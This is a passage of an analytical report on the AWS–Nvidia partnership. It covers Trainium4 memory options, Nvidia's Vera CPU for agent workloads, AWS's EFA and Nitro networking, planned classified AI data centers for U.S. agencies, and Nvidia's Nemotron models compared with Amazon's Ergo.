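Counterpoint Research named Trainium4 as the first chip to use NVHBM, but TechRadar noted that Annapurna hadn't said which chip would use it. In its text, Nvidia mentions Trainium4 only in connection with NVLink Fusion, and the first Trainium4 chips are unlikely to use NVHBM because of the timing. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Trainium4 would have eight stacks of HBM4, and Amazon expects the chip to be in production around the time HBM4E is due. Moving the controller out of the accelerator would also mean redesigning a nearly finished chip.

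Faster standard memory can explain why Amazon raised Trainium4's bandwidth target by 25%, even though the increase is close to what Nvidia claims for NVHBM. Rubin gets nearly as much bandwidth from ordinary HBM4. A later Trainium chip is a better candidate for NVHBM. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* reports that Nvidia plans custom HBM for its own Feynman GPUs, which are due in 2028.

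### What each company gains and the new dependence

NVLink Fusion mainly saves Amazon time. A new chip loses value every month it waits for a working rack, because competitors' chips keep improving. NVHBM could save time too, since Nvidia plans to test one design with several memory makers. The choice of memory supplier also affects performance. SemiAnalysis attributed Trainium2's slow memory to Samsung's version of HBM. For Trainium3, Amazon switched to SK Hynix and Micron and got 70% more bandwidth from the same number of stacks.

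Nvidia can still make sales when a customer chooses a rival chip. Counterpoint Research pointed out that Nvidia can now supply the links, rack, software and memory design for an accelerator it didn't make. It may earn less on each of these sales than it does on GPUs. SemiAnalysis believed that AWS had negotiated good terms and was unlikely to be paying prices that give Nvidia its usual gross margin of about 75%, because Nvidia wants large customers to keep building around its systems.

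Nvidia also takes a risk by helping improve a chip that could replace some of its GPUs. But Amazon has designed several generations of Trainium without Nvidia and would probably build the next one anyway. Nvidia would rather have a share of that spending than none, and more GPUs would be easy to install later in a data center full of MGX racks.

Xie and colleagues expect Amazon to begin selling Trainium outside AWS with Trainium3, which doesn't use NVLink. If Amazon later sold an NVLink version, it would compete with Nvidia for customers while relying on it for switches and chiplets. Nvidia would know roughly how many systems Amazon planned to build, and could put its own racks first when parts were scarce. There is no evidence that it intends to, but the contract terms that might prevent it aren't public.

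Amazon can limit its dependence on NVLink by keeping a second version of the chip that uses Amazon's own NeuronLink. It pays for two designs, but it can shift production to the NeuronLink version if Nvidia is late or raises prices. This is probably the strongest reason to expect Amazon to keep NeuronLink even if the NVLink version succeeds.

Memory would be harder to replace. Amazon could buy NVHBM from more than one memory maker, but every stack would use Nvidia's base die and private link. An accelerator designed for that link has no controller for standard HBM, so Amazon would have to change the chip to go back to it, which can take a year or more. TechRadar reported that only NVLink Fusion customers can get NVHBM. If Amazon relied on the memory, it might have to stay in the program even after its own links made NVLink unnecessary.

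## Nvidia's CPUs and network equipment inside Amazon's cloud

Nvidia also wants to sell AWS the general-purpose processors, network adapters and switches used alongside its GPUs, but AWS already designs its own version of each. By December 2026 AWS was using Nvidia's Vera CPU in its largest Rubin servers, but it still used its own network to connect the GPU servers it rents out.

### Why agents need CPUs

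Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests. The table shows one turn of the agent's loop and the start of the next.

| Step | What happens | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The control program combines the request, the relevant code and earlier results into a prompt. | CPU |
| 2 | The model processes the prompt and generates an instruction to change one file and rerun the tests. | GPU or Trainium, with a host CPU supplying the work |
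| 3 | The control program checks that the agent may do this and opens a sandbox. | CPU |
| 4 | Ordinary software in the sandbox compiles the changed program and runs the tests. | CPU |
| 5 | The control program adds the error messages to the prompt. | CPU |
| 6 | The model processes the new text and generates the next instruction. | GPU or Trainium |

Compiling and testing run on the CPU because they would leave most of a GPU's calculating units with nothing to do.

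As accelerators get faster, CPU work takes up a larger share of an agent's running time. Suppose an agent takes 50 turns, each requiring 1,000 tokens from the model and two seconds of CPU work. If the model generates 400 tokens a second, the job takes 225 seconds, and a CPU 1.8 times as fast would cut that by 20%. At 2,200 tokens a second, the job takes 123 seconds, and the same faster CPU would cut that by 36%.

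Nvidia published an analysis of 163,594 real agent sessions, over 97% of which had a unique pattern of steps. In one 33-minute session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main agent spent most of the time on a single long sequence, with short bursts in which helper agents worked in parallel. Nvidia concluded that data centers need one CPU design with fast cores, rather than several specialized designs. The session does support fast cores, since they shorten the sequence that the user is waiting for. The case for a single design is weaker, because a cloud company runs thousands of sessions at once, which partly evens out their differences, and it can send different jobs to different servers.

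How far Nvidia's warning about idle GPUs applies also depends on the workload. In a busy cloud service, a GPU can serve other users while one agent's tests run, so a slow CPU mostly just makes the user wait. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to slow CPUs because developers often wait for a whole batch of attempts to finish before they update the model. A few slow sandboxes can then hold up a large group of GPUs.

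Demand for CPUs is rising. On NVIDIA's August call, Kress said Grace, the company's previous CPU, had brought in more than $5 billion in 12 months, and that she expected CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. OpenAI's first AWS contract, in November 2025, allowed OpenAI to expand to tens of millions of CPUs for agents. AWS is also adding servers with AMD processors as agents increase demand, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS EC2 compute evolves for agentic and physical AI* (2026).

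### Vera with and without GPUs

Vera has 88 cores designed by Nvidia, whereas Grace used 72 designed by Arm. A Vera core can run two programs at once, and Nvidia divides the core's resources between them in advance, so a busy sandbox has less effect on the speed of another on the same core. ServeTheHome reported that all 88 cores are on one die, while smaller dies handle memory and connections to other devices. Data can therefore move between cores without leaving the die, unlike in AMD's server chips, whose cores are spread across several dies. The drawback is that a single die has room for fewer cores.

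Vera uses a low-power type of memory also found in phones and laptops. The memory holds up to 1.5 terabytes and can supply 1.2 terabytes per second, more than twice Grace's rate. The higher rate helps when many sandboxes need data at the same time.

Vera's first role is as a host CPU, with each Vera serving two Rubin GPUs. It starts their jobs, schedules their requests and moves data in and out. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* describes trays with two CPUs and four GPUs, so a 72-GPU rack has 36 Veras. A private Nvidia link carries up to 1.8 terabytes per second between a Vera and its GPUs, and each can use the other's memory directly.

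When an agent pauses to wait for the tests, the GPU can use this link to move the agent's KV cache into Vera's memory, which can be more than twice as large as the two GPUs' high-bandwidth memory combined. If half the link's capacity serves each direction, moving a 20-gigabyte cache back would take about 22 milliseconds. Vera's memory is far too slow to replace the GPUs' own, but storing the cache there frees scarce GPU memory without having to recalculate the cache later.

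AWS has used Nvidia CPUs this way since 2025, when it introduced servers that combined Grace with Blackwell GPUs. Vera followed on December 1, 2026, in the 72-GPU Rubin servers. If 60% of the 2 million GPUs are Rubin chips in racks of this kind, AWS will also receive 600,000 Veras, because the CPUs are built into the racks.

Vera is also designed to run in servers without GPUs. Nvidia's datasheet describes a liquid-cooled rack with 256 Veras and 22,528 cores. At their highest power setting, the CPUs alone would draw 115 kilowatts, nearly as much as a whole Blackwell Ultra rack. Nvidia also offers Vera for smaller, air-cooled servers that accept other companies' network cards. These would probably suit AWS better, because the large rack comes with Nvidia's BlueField processors and, according to ServeTheHome, its Spectrum-X network equipment.

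Kress said in August that Vera shipments to AWS would start that quarter, which ended in late October. She also said AWS would use some Vera chips with Rubin and others on their own. But on December 1, Buck wrote that the companies were still "working to bring" Vera-based infrastructure to AWS, the phrase Amazon had used in August. The first shipments may have been host CPUs for the Rubin racks, or standalone chips for testing. AWS has not announced a date, price or quantity for standalone Vera servers.

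### How fast Vera is

Kress told investors that Vera completed agentic tasks 1.8 times faster on SPEC, an industry-standard set of CPU tests. ServeTheHome reported that Nvidia had selected the parts of SPEC CPU 2026 that it thought most resembled an agent's work. Vera was closer to 1.5 times faster on data-processing tests. The datasheet breaks the agent figure down into 1.7 times for compiling and for analyzing code, and 1.9 times for running Python programs.

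The comparison also favors Vera because Nvidia chose AMD's EPYC 9755, which has 128 cores and a modest top speed, according to ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA's Vera CPU*. AMD sells other versions with fewer, faster cores for jobs where per-core speed matters most. Nvidia's results also count as estimates because they come from a pre-production machine.

The two chips are almost equal in total work. A pair of Veras scored 925 on the full set of integer tests, and a pair of the AMD chips scored 898, only 3% less. Vera has far fewer cores, so each Vera core did about 1.5 times as much work as an AMD core. Quartz (2026) noted that Nvidia used the same compiler for both chips, but ServeTheHome found published results above 1,000 for the same AMD chip with AMD's own compiler, and above 1,200 for AMD chips with more cores. A customer who wants one agent to finish quickly might therefore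 choose Vera, while one who wants to run as many sandboxes as possible could do better with AMD.

The closest thing to an independent test comes from Phoronix, a site that specializes in Linux. On average, Vera was about 11% faster than AMD's high-speed EPYC 9575F and 55% faster than Intel's Xeon 6980P, HotHardware reported. The AMD chip has only 64 cores, so Vera's small lead may come partly from having more cores. Phoronix ran the tests at Nvidia's headquarters, and Nvidia limited them to the chip's intended uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*. Phoronix also couldn't measure power consumption, which matters a great deal to AWS.

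AMD has since introduced Venice, which has up to 256 cores. Nvidia estimates that Vera is up to 1.5 times as fast as Venice per core on agent-like tests, but it inferred Venice's results on individual tests from an overall score of 2,070 and the behavior of an older AMD chip. If that score was for two chips, as Vera's score of 925 was, Venice does more than twice as much total work as Vera. AMD's comparison is no more reliable, since it estimated Vera's performance by scaling up results for Grace.

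Vera appears to have very fast cores, and Nvidia's figure of 1.8 times is plausible for some tasks against some chips. But the figure isn't a good guide to what an AWS customer would gain, because the alternative on AWS is often Graviton5, which Nvidia left out of these comparisons.

### Why AWS would offer Vera and Graviton5

Graviton5 is the latest of Amazon's own general-purpose CPUs. AWS introduced it in December 2025 and said it was up to 25% faster than Graviton4.

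| | Vera | Graviton5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 88 | 192 |
| Core design | Nvidia's own | Licensed from Arm |
| Direct link to Rubin GPUs | Yes | No |
| Standalone servers on AWS, December 2026 | In preparation | On sale |

Both chips use Arm's instruction set, so customers can run much of the same software on either. The core counts suggest that Amazon built Graviton5 to serve many customers at once, while Nvidia built Vera to finish each task quickly. Dotson reported that at re:Invent 2026, AWS added Graviton5 servers with up to 600 gigabits per second of networking, and others with up to 120 terabytes of local storage or 3 terabytes of memory. Many of these servers' uses, such as databases and chip design, have little to do with agents.

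Graviton is probably cheaper for AWS to supply because Amazon doesn't pay another chip designer's profit margin. Vera can still be worth a higher price to some customers. If it finished a test run in half the time, AWS could charge twice as much per hour and the customer would get the result sooner for the same total price. Customers could justify an even larger premium for reinforcement learning when expensive GPUs sit idle until the results arrive.

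AWS already rents out Intel and AMD processors alongside Graviton, so adding Vera fits its usual practice. Amazon called Vera "an additional option" for agents and gave no sign that it would replace Graviton. A second source of fast CPUs would also help during a shortage. Xie and colleagues think Amazon could make a strong case for selling Graviton to other companies, so Nvidia may eventually compete with it outside AWS too.

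### How EFA and Nitro work

The scale-out network carries data between racks. In an ordinary network connection, a program passes data to the operating system, which divides it into packets and usually sends them along one path. A crowded switch on that path delays everything behind it. With EFA, the network card takes data directly from the GPU's memory and spreads the packets over many paths. The packets can arrive in any order, and the sending card quickly resends any that go missing. AWS relies on Nvidia's GPUDirect RDMA for the direct access to GPU memory.

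AWS has increased EFA's capacity with each recent generation of GPU. The table's figures come from AWS for Blackwell, AWS (2026) for Blackwell Ultra and AiSeek for Rubin.

| Server | Total EFA capacity | Capacity per GPU | Time for each GPU to send 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 Blackwell GPUs | 28.8 terabits per second | 0.4 terabits per second | 2 seconds |
| 8 Blackwell Ultra GPUs | 6.4 | 0.8 | 1 second |
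| 72 Rubin GPUs | 115.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 seconds |

These times assume full speed, which real networks rarely sustain. For training, consistency can matter as much as the maximum.

EFA runs on Nitro cards, which are small computers inside each server. They are separate from the processor that runs customers' programs, so a faulty or hostile program is less likely to interfere with them. AWS can also update Nitro's software while customers' jobs continue, which it has stressed for AI because an interruption can delay a long training run. The seventh-generation card, new in December 2026, carries up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as its predecessor, and handles ten times as many messages, Haranas reported. That capacity matches the figure for one Rubin GPU.

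AWS began designing network equipment long before the AI boom. Commercial equipment was expensive and included features AWS didn't need, and AWS had to wait for the manufacturer to fix faults. Amazon bought Annapurna Labs in 2015 and has used Annapurna's chips in Nitro, which gives different kinds of servers the same security and management system. A server with Nvidia GPUs, Trainium chips or only Graviton CPUs can join the same network, and AWS's engineers need to understand only one design.

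AWS's custom network matches the capacity of Nvidia's, which Nvidia advertises as 1.6 terabits per second per Rubin GPU with its own adapters. Garman said at re:Invent that EFA gives GPU customers leading performance and stability among clouds shared by many customers, but he was promoting AWS's product. Equal capacity also doesn't establish which network is faster when thousands of GPUs use it at once.

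### What AWS agreed to do with Spectrum and ConnectX

Nvidia's ConnectX adapters connect servers to a network, and its Spectrum switches direct the traffic between them. Spectrum-X combines the two and is tuned for AI. ConnectX does much the same job as a Nitro card running EFA.

In its account of the March agreement, AWS wrote only that the companies were collaborating on Spectrum networking. Reuters reported that month, from an interview with Buck, that the deal included putting Nvidia's ConnectX and Spectrum-X equipment in AWS data centers. Buck said AWS would "of course" continue with its own equipment, and that the companies were deploying Nvidia's equipment for important workloads and AWS's biggest AI customers.

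The August announcement is less definite about network equipment. The joint press release mentions collaboration on Spectrum, while Amazon's article refers to "advanced networking technology" for large training runs. Neither gives a number of switches or adapters. Amazon also wrote that all its EC2 instances with Nvidia GPUs or Trainium chips use Nitro and EFA. When Kress described the expanded AWS deal to investors that day, she listed GPUs, CPUs, open models and robotics but no network equipment.

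Nvidia's equipment isn't replacing EFA for ordinary customers. The Rubin servers AWS launched in December, after the August announcement, use the newest version of EFA.

The two could still work together, because EFA traffic can travel over Ethernet switches. AWS could install Spectrum switches between its Nitro cards without changing anything the customer sees. It could also build separate clusters with ConnectX and Spectrum-X for a few very large customers. Buck's description fits separate clusters better, and Amazon's statement about EC2 instances doesn't rule them out. The companies haven't confirmed either arrangement or said whether any of the equipment is running.

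### Selling whole systems to a company that makes its own parts

Buck told Reuters that good inference requires all seven chips in Nvidia's current lineup, and that AWS planned to use them. Amazon has an alternative to each chip.

| Job | Nvidia's part | Amazon's alternative | In AWS's 72-GPU Rubin servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI calculations | Rubin | Trainium | Nvidia's |
| Host CPU | Vera | Graviton | Nvidia's |
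| Scale-up links | NVLink switch | NeuronLink | Nvidia's |
| Scale-out adapter | ConnectX | Nitro with EFA | Amazon's |
| Security and storage traffic | BlueField | Nitro | Amazon's |
| Scale-out switch | Spectrum | AWS's own switches | Not disclosed |
| Very fast token generation | Groq | Trainium3SR | None announced |

AWS uses Nvidia's parts where they connect to the GPU through a proprietary link. Vera is the only CPU with a direct, shared-memory link to Rubin, and only NVLink connects the 72 GPUs to each other. Network cards connect through PCIe, which any company can use, so AWS can use its own Nitro cards instead. This suggests AWS buys only the Nvidia parts that the design requires.

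Nvidia has a financial reason to sell more of the parts, since its estimate of $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt includes CPUs, networking and Groq hardware. It also has a technical argument, because it tests its parts together. Tom's Hardware reported that robots can assemble Nvidia's standard Vera Rubin tray in about five minutes, compared with two and a half hours by hand for the previous generation. AWS has to adapt and test the tray with its own cards. That extra work may be one reason AWS opened its Rubin servers after Oracle and Google, though AWS hasn't explained the delay.

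The full package makes the most sense for buyers that don't design their own chips. Kress described a large market of companies and governments with "no interest in designing their own custom silicon". AWS is much harder to sell anything except GPUs. Selling it CPUs may become harder still, because its 2025 agreement to use NVLink Fusion with Graviton could eventually let it connect its own CPU to Nvidia's GPUs and leave out Vera as well.

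## AI data centers for the U.S. government

AWS and Nvidia plan to build AI factories with 100,000 GPUs for federal work too secret for an ordinary cloud. Amazon gave that number in August 2026 but did not disclose dates, a location or a customer.

The 100,000 GPUs are probably part of the 2 million. Amazon wrote that the 2 million would go across its global infrastructure, "including AI factories", and it also calls the government sites AI factories. But Amazon doesn't directly say that the 100,000 are included, so they could be extra or arrive after 2028.

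### What Impact Level 6 covers

Amazon says the GPUs are for work at "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and above". Impact Levels are the Defense Department's scale for which information a cloud service may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, sets the rules. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) has four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, because the department merged levels 1 and 3 into them years ago. The table's last column comes from AWS's *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide*, a web page on its own approvals.

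| Level | Information | Staff with access | Approved AWS regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public, or unclassified with low sensitivity | Any nationality | US East, US West, GovCloud |
| 4 | Unclassified but controlled by law or policy | U.S. citizens, nationals and other "U.S. persons" | GovCloud |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems | Same as Level 4 | GovCloud |
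| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | U.S. citizens only | Secret |

Amazon called Level 6 "one of the highest government security classifications", which is a little misleading. Level 6 is the top of DISA's scale, but it covers data only up to Secret, which ranks between Confidential and Top Secret in the U.S. classification system. DISA leaves anything above Secret to other policies, so "and above" must mean Top Secret work. Amazon hasn't said how many GPUs each level will get, which matters because a site approved only for Secret data can't process Top Secret data.

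### What a classified region needs

AWS groups its data centers into regions, each of which can run AWS's services on its own. A classified region is a separate copy of the cloud, cut off from the public internet and from AWS's commercial regions. Under DISA's rules, even the systems AWS uses to manage a Level 6 service must be inside the closed environment. Defense users reach the service through private connections to SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret information, or through other approved lines. Engineers inside can't download updates directly, so new software and AI models must go through a controlled transfer first.

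Staff need at least the background investigation for a Secret clearance, and those whose work could affect the whole government need a more thorough one. Cleaners in the server room also need an investigation or an escort. The building must be approved for classified work at or above the level of the data inside. Federal agencies can share servers if software keeps their work apart, but their hardware must be physically separate from other customers' machines.

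These rules make GPUs in classified regions harder to rent to new customers than ordinary ones. When a company stops using a GPU in a commercial region, AWS can quickly rent it to someone else. In a Secret region, only federal agencies and contractors with classified work can rent it. AWS will probably need more spare chips to do the same amount of work, and will have to charge more or accept a lower return.

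AWS also needs approval before agencies can use the chips. DISA grants provisional authorizations to individual cloud services, rather than to companies or buildings. An official at each agency must then accept the remaining risk for that agency's system. AWS already has an authorization for its Secret Region, which should help, but approving new buildings and new kinds of GPU server could still take time.

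AWS has long experience with this process. According to Amazon, it opened GovCloud for sensitive unclassified work in 2011, its first Top Secret region in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017. It has since added a second region of each kind, most recently Secret-West in 2025. AWS says its Secret cloud also meets the intelligence agencies' security standard. In mid-2026 it opened a version for defense contractors' own classified work, with Northrop Grumman as the first user, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026).

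### AWS's own sites or the government's

AWS installs AWS AI Factories in customers' own data centers, and the customers provide the space, power and network connection. Amazon built the product for every classification level, including Top Secret. A customer can also share its factory with others it trusts, such as several agencies in one national program, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026).

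Amazon used the same name for the August plan, but said the GPUs would run on "AWS's secure infrastructure", which sounds more like its own classified regions. The GPUs' location affects who has to find the land and electricity. At the rate estimated for the whole order, 100,000 GPUs would need about 370 megawatts. To prepare for El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expanded its computing center's power supply to only 85 megawatts. Few agencies could provide 370 megawatts themselves, so most of the GPUs will probably go into AWS's own buildings.

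But a customer-owned site of this size is possible. The Saudi company HUMAIN plans to provide a data center for up to 150,000 AI chips, which AWS would install and run. That total includes chips other than Nvidia's.

### The $50 billion program

Amazon had already said on November 24, 2025, that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for U.S. agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025). It planned to break ground in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions, but gave no completion date. In mid-2026, Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public-sector business, still called the 1.3 gigawatts a "goal," Washington Technology reported.

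Amazon hasn't said whether the 100,000 GPUs are part of this program, but the program has enough power for them, covers the same classified regions and already included Nvidia equipment. At the estimated $170,000 per GPU for a complete site, they would cost about $17 billion, or about a third of the $50 billion. If they are part of the program, the August announcement gave the number of GPUs that part of an existing commitment would pay for, and added no money to it.

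The program's $50 billion budget works out to about $38 billion per gigawatt, well below Huang's figure of about $60 billion. Amazon may intend to fill much of the space with its cheaper Trainium chips, which are also part of the program, or the budget may leave out some costs.

### No public customer

No agency has announced a contract for the 100,000 GPUs, but an intelligence agency could have reserved a large share in secret. AWS says it can't disclose many of its defense customers.

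AWS already has contracts that agencies could use to rent the GPUs. It has served the intelligence agencies since a $600 million CIA contract in 2013, and it has large cloud contracts with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. AWS shares the Defense Department's main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, with Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

Recent orders are much smaller than the plan. The Missile Defense Agency gave AWS a $398 million order for services from Level 5 up to Top Secret, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). The Air Force signed a $581 million deal but initially provided only about $3.5 million, according to CRN's *AWS Wins $581M Cloud Deal From U.S. Air Force’s Cloud One Program*. The two total less than $1 billion and cover all kinds of cloud services.

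The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains U.S. nuclear weapons, is a plausible user of these data centers. In June 2026 it opened an environment on AWS for Secret data, including nuclear weapons information. Its first projects there will be part of the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. NNSA (2026) announced this two months before the Nvidia plan and didn't say how many GPUs it would use.

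Amazon would pay to build the capacity and recover the money from agencies' rent, so it carries the risk that they won't have the budget. In June 2026 the White House ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. But *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) pointed out that the White House's $87.6 billion emergency budget request that month had no dedicated money for the AI software this requires. Military commands mostly buy such software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs. Cloud services compete for the same money, since the Air Force's first $3.5 million was also for operations and maintenance. Lackey acknowledged that his company sells military planning software and would benefit from more funding.

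### How the plan compares with government supercomputers

The Energy Department owns the largest publicly known government machines.

| System | Accelerators | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AWS–Nvidia government plan | 100,000 Nvidia GPUs | Planned, no date |
| Solstice, Argonne National Laboratory | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Announced in October 2025 |
| Aurora, Argonne | About 64,000 from Intel | In use |
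| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | About 44,000 from AMD | In use, for classified work |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | About 38,000 from AMD | In use |

The plan calls for more than twice as many chips as El Capitan has, and the gap in AI computing power would be much larger because the new GPUs are faster. But El Capitan's chips can all work on one physics simulation, at the high precision such simulations need. AWS will have to divide its GPUs between at least two classification levels, so no single job could use all of them.

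The government is still buying its own machines. Lux, an AMD system at Oak Ridge, opened in November 2026 as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). NNSA (2026) announced that Los Alamos National Laboratory will get two systems, Mission and Vision, built on Nvidia's Vera Rubin. An agency can therefore get Nvidia's latest chips without renting them from a cloud company, though it has to provide the building and staff.

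### Do agencies lack classified AI capacity?

Amazon justifies the plan by saying that agencies need secure AI infrastructure "to keep pace with national security demands". Garman said the $50 billion program "removes the technology barriers that have held government back". Agencies can't move Secret work to a commercial region when they run short of GPUs for classified work, so that shortage could persist even if ordinary GPUs were plentiful.

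There is no public, independent measure of such a shortage, and Amazon benefits from saying the shortage exists. Its competitors seem to expect demand too. The neocloud CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for intelligence and defense agencies, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026).

Amazon's discounts suggest that limited capacity isn't the only obstacle to moving government work to AWS. Amazon is offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 to make the move, because the cost has kept some of their work on older systems. Amazon said the CIA plans to use the credits. But much of this work is probably ordinary software that doesn't need GPUs, so agencies could be slow to move their old systems and still be short of chips for AI.

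### Dependence on a few suppliers

Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military has given private companies too much control over important technology. They write that the military mostly rents its AI, which limits its ability to oversee the models and data behind decisions such as which targets to strike. They want the government to keep buying commercial technology but rebuild its own expertise and take charge of key parts of the infrastructure, especially the data systems, even if this costs more at first.

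The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how this dependence can cause trouble. Amazon named Anthropic's Claude among the models that its $50 billion program would offer agencies. In February 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By September the Defense Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026). Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement.

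Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also sees a danger in relying on one supplier. He said the dispute showed that military rules can't be "in the hands of one private company". He was defending the government's freedom to use AI as it chooses, while Toh and Mullins want closer public control over that use.

Replacing AWS would probably be harder than replacing one AI model, since the GPUs can run models from many developers. CRN noted that defense cloud contracts are hard to replace once an agency has integrated the service. DISA requires cloud companies to return an agency's data in a standard format on request, but an agency that left AWS would still have to adapt the software it built around AWS's services.

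Agencies can also use Microsoft's competing cloud for Secret work, described in Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Using several clouds would protect an agency from one company's outage or price increase, but it would do little to reduce dependence on Nvidia if those clouds all ran Nvidia's GPUs. The Trainium chips in Amazon's program could reduce that dependence while increasing reliance on Amazon.

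### Who can check how agencies use the GPUs

The new infrastructure is likely to support work from intelligence analysis to military planning, according to Deseret News (2025). The public will see little of this work. Contract notices may list a price and an agency, but rarely which models the agency runs or what decisions they influence.

DISA's approval process doesn't fill this gap, because it tests whether a cloud protects information, and a secure system can still run an unreliable targeting model. AWS can't check much either, because the Nitro design that prevents its staff from seeing customers' work also prevents them from noticing misuse.

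The government responds that oversight happens inside the classified system. Lackey reported that the White House made "assurance" and "accountability" two of the four pillars of its June order on AI in national security. Congressional committees and inspectors general can also examine classified programs without exposing secrets, but they need enough technical staff with clearances to understand the systems, and the public mostly has to trust their conclusions.

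## Nvidia's open models, data software and robotics tools at Amazon

The August 2026 agreement also covers open models, data processing and robotics, but nearly everything in these three areas was already in use. Amazon listed them under what customers "can use today", separately from its new commitments.

| Product | On AWS since | Later change, before August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 models | December 2025 | Larger versions arrived in March and June 2026 |
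| Apache Spark on Nvidia GPUs | 2020 | AWS added the cheaper G7 GPU servers in June 2026 |
| GPU indexing in OpenSearch | December 2025 | It became the default in the serverless version by June 2026 |
| Isaac Sim for robotics | 2024 or earlier | Nvidia's Cosmos models joined it in December 2025 |

Only the robotics item describes unfinished work, and that work began years earlier. Amazon wrote that Amazon Robotics, which builds its warehouse robots, "is integrating" Nvidia's tools, but gave no date or number of robots.

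### Nemotron and why Nvidia gives it away

Nemotron is Nvidia's family of language models. Nemotron 3 comes in three sizes: Nano has about 32 billion parameters, Super 120 billion and Ultra 550 billion. All three are mixture-of-experts models that use roughly a tenth of their parameters for each token.

Most of their layers are Mamba layers. In an ordinary model, attention layers compare every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the computation. A Mamba layer reads the input once and compresses it into a fixed-size memory. This takes much less computation for long inputs, but the layer can lose exact details, so Nvidia keeps a few attention layers to retrieve them, according to ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA builds open models for the age of AI*. Nvidia publishes the training data and methods as well as the parameters, so other developers can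 adapt a model or train their own version.

AWS offers Nemotron on Bedrock and SageMaker. Bedrock customers send text to the model and don't manage servers, according to AWS's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). On SageMaker, AWS's service for building and running models, customers rent the servers and can retrain the model on their own data. Ultra requires a machine such as the ml.p5en.48xlarge, according to AWS News' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2026). That machine has eight large Nvidia GPUs, and customers pay for them even when nobody is using the model. Bedrock is therefore better for occasional use, and SageMaker for companies that keep a model busy or need to change it.

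Bryan Catanzaro, one of the Nvidia vice presidents in charge of Nemotron, gave two reasons for the program in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. The first is that Nvidia must understand AI models to design chips for them. For example, it trained its larger Nemotron 3 models in a four-bit number format that it was building into its Blackwell GPUs. Catanzaro said this knowledge allows Nvidia "to continue to exist as a company", and that Nvidia can't learn enough by asking customers, because they keep their most expensive research secret.

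That reason explains why Nvidia builds models but only partly explains why it gives them away. Catanzaro's second reason, that Nvidia sells more equipment whenever more people build with AI, explains this better. A company that charges for its models has to worry about helping competitors, but Nvidia can sell GPUs to those competitors too.

Nvidia also has a defensive motive. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Chinese open models increasingly run well on other companies' chips, and that Nemotron gives developers a reason to stay with Nvidia. Catanzaro said Nvidia wasn't trying to prevent competition, but a free model designed around Nvidia's GPUs makes those GPUs more attractive whatever the intention.

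Nemotron's weakness is the quality of its largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. Amazon (2026) reported that Ultra solved 3.7% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, while Amazon's new Ergo model solved 74.2%. Amazon ran that test itself, but an independent leaderboard for automating office work shows a similar gap, with Ultra at 3 points and Ergo at 70. The gap is much smaller on GDPval-AA, another test of professional work, where Ultra scored 78.7 and Ergo scored 86.2. Ultra may therefore be good enough for some office tasks, but it is a poor choice for difficult coding. Nvidia plans to release the first of its Nemotron 4 models in early 2027 (NVIDIA, 2026).

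### Amazon's Ergo

On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. Ergo uses about as many parameters per token as Nemotron 3 Ultra but has twice as many in total.

Amazon also tested Ergo on private software tasks drawn from its own businesses, and Ergo solved 65.4% of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, solved 58.6%, and Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task, about 10% less than Kimi. Because the tasks are private, developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't check the results either. On the public DeepSWE test, Kimi led with 77.9%.

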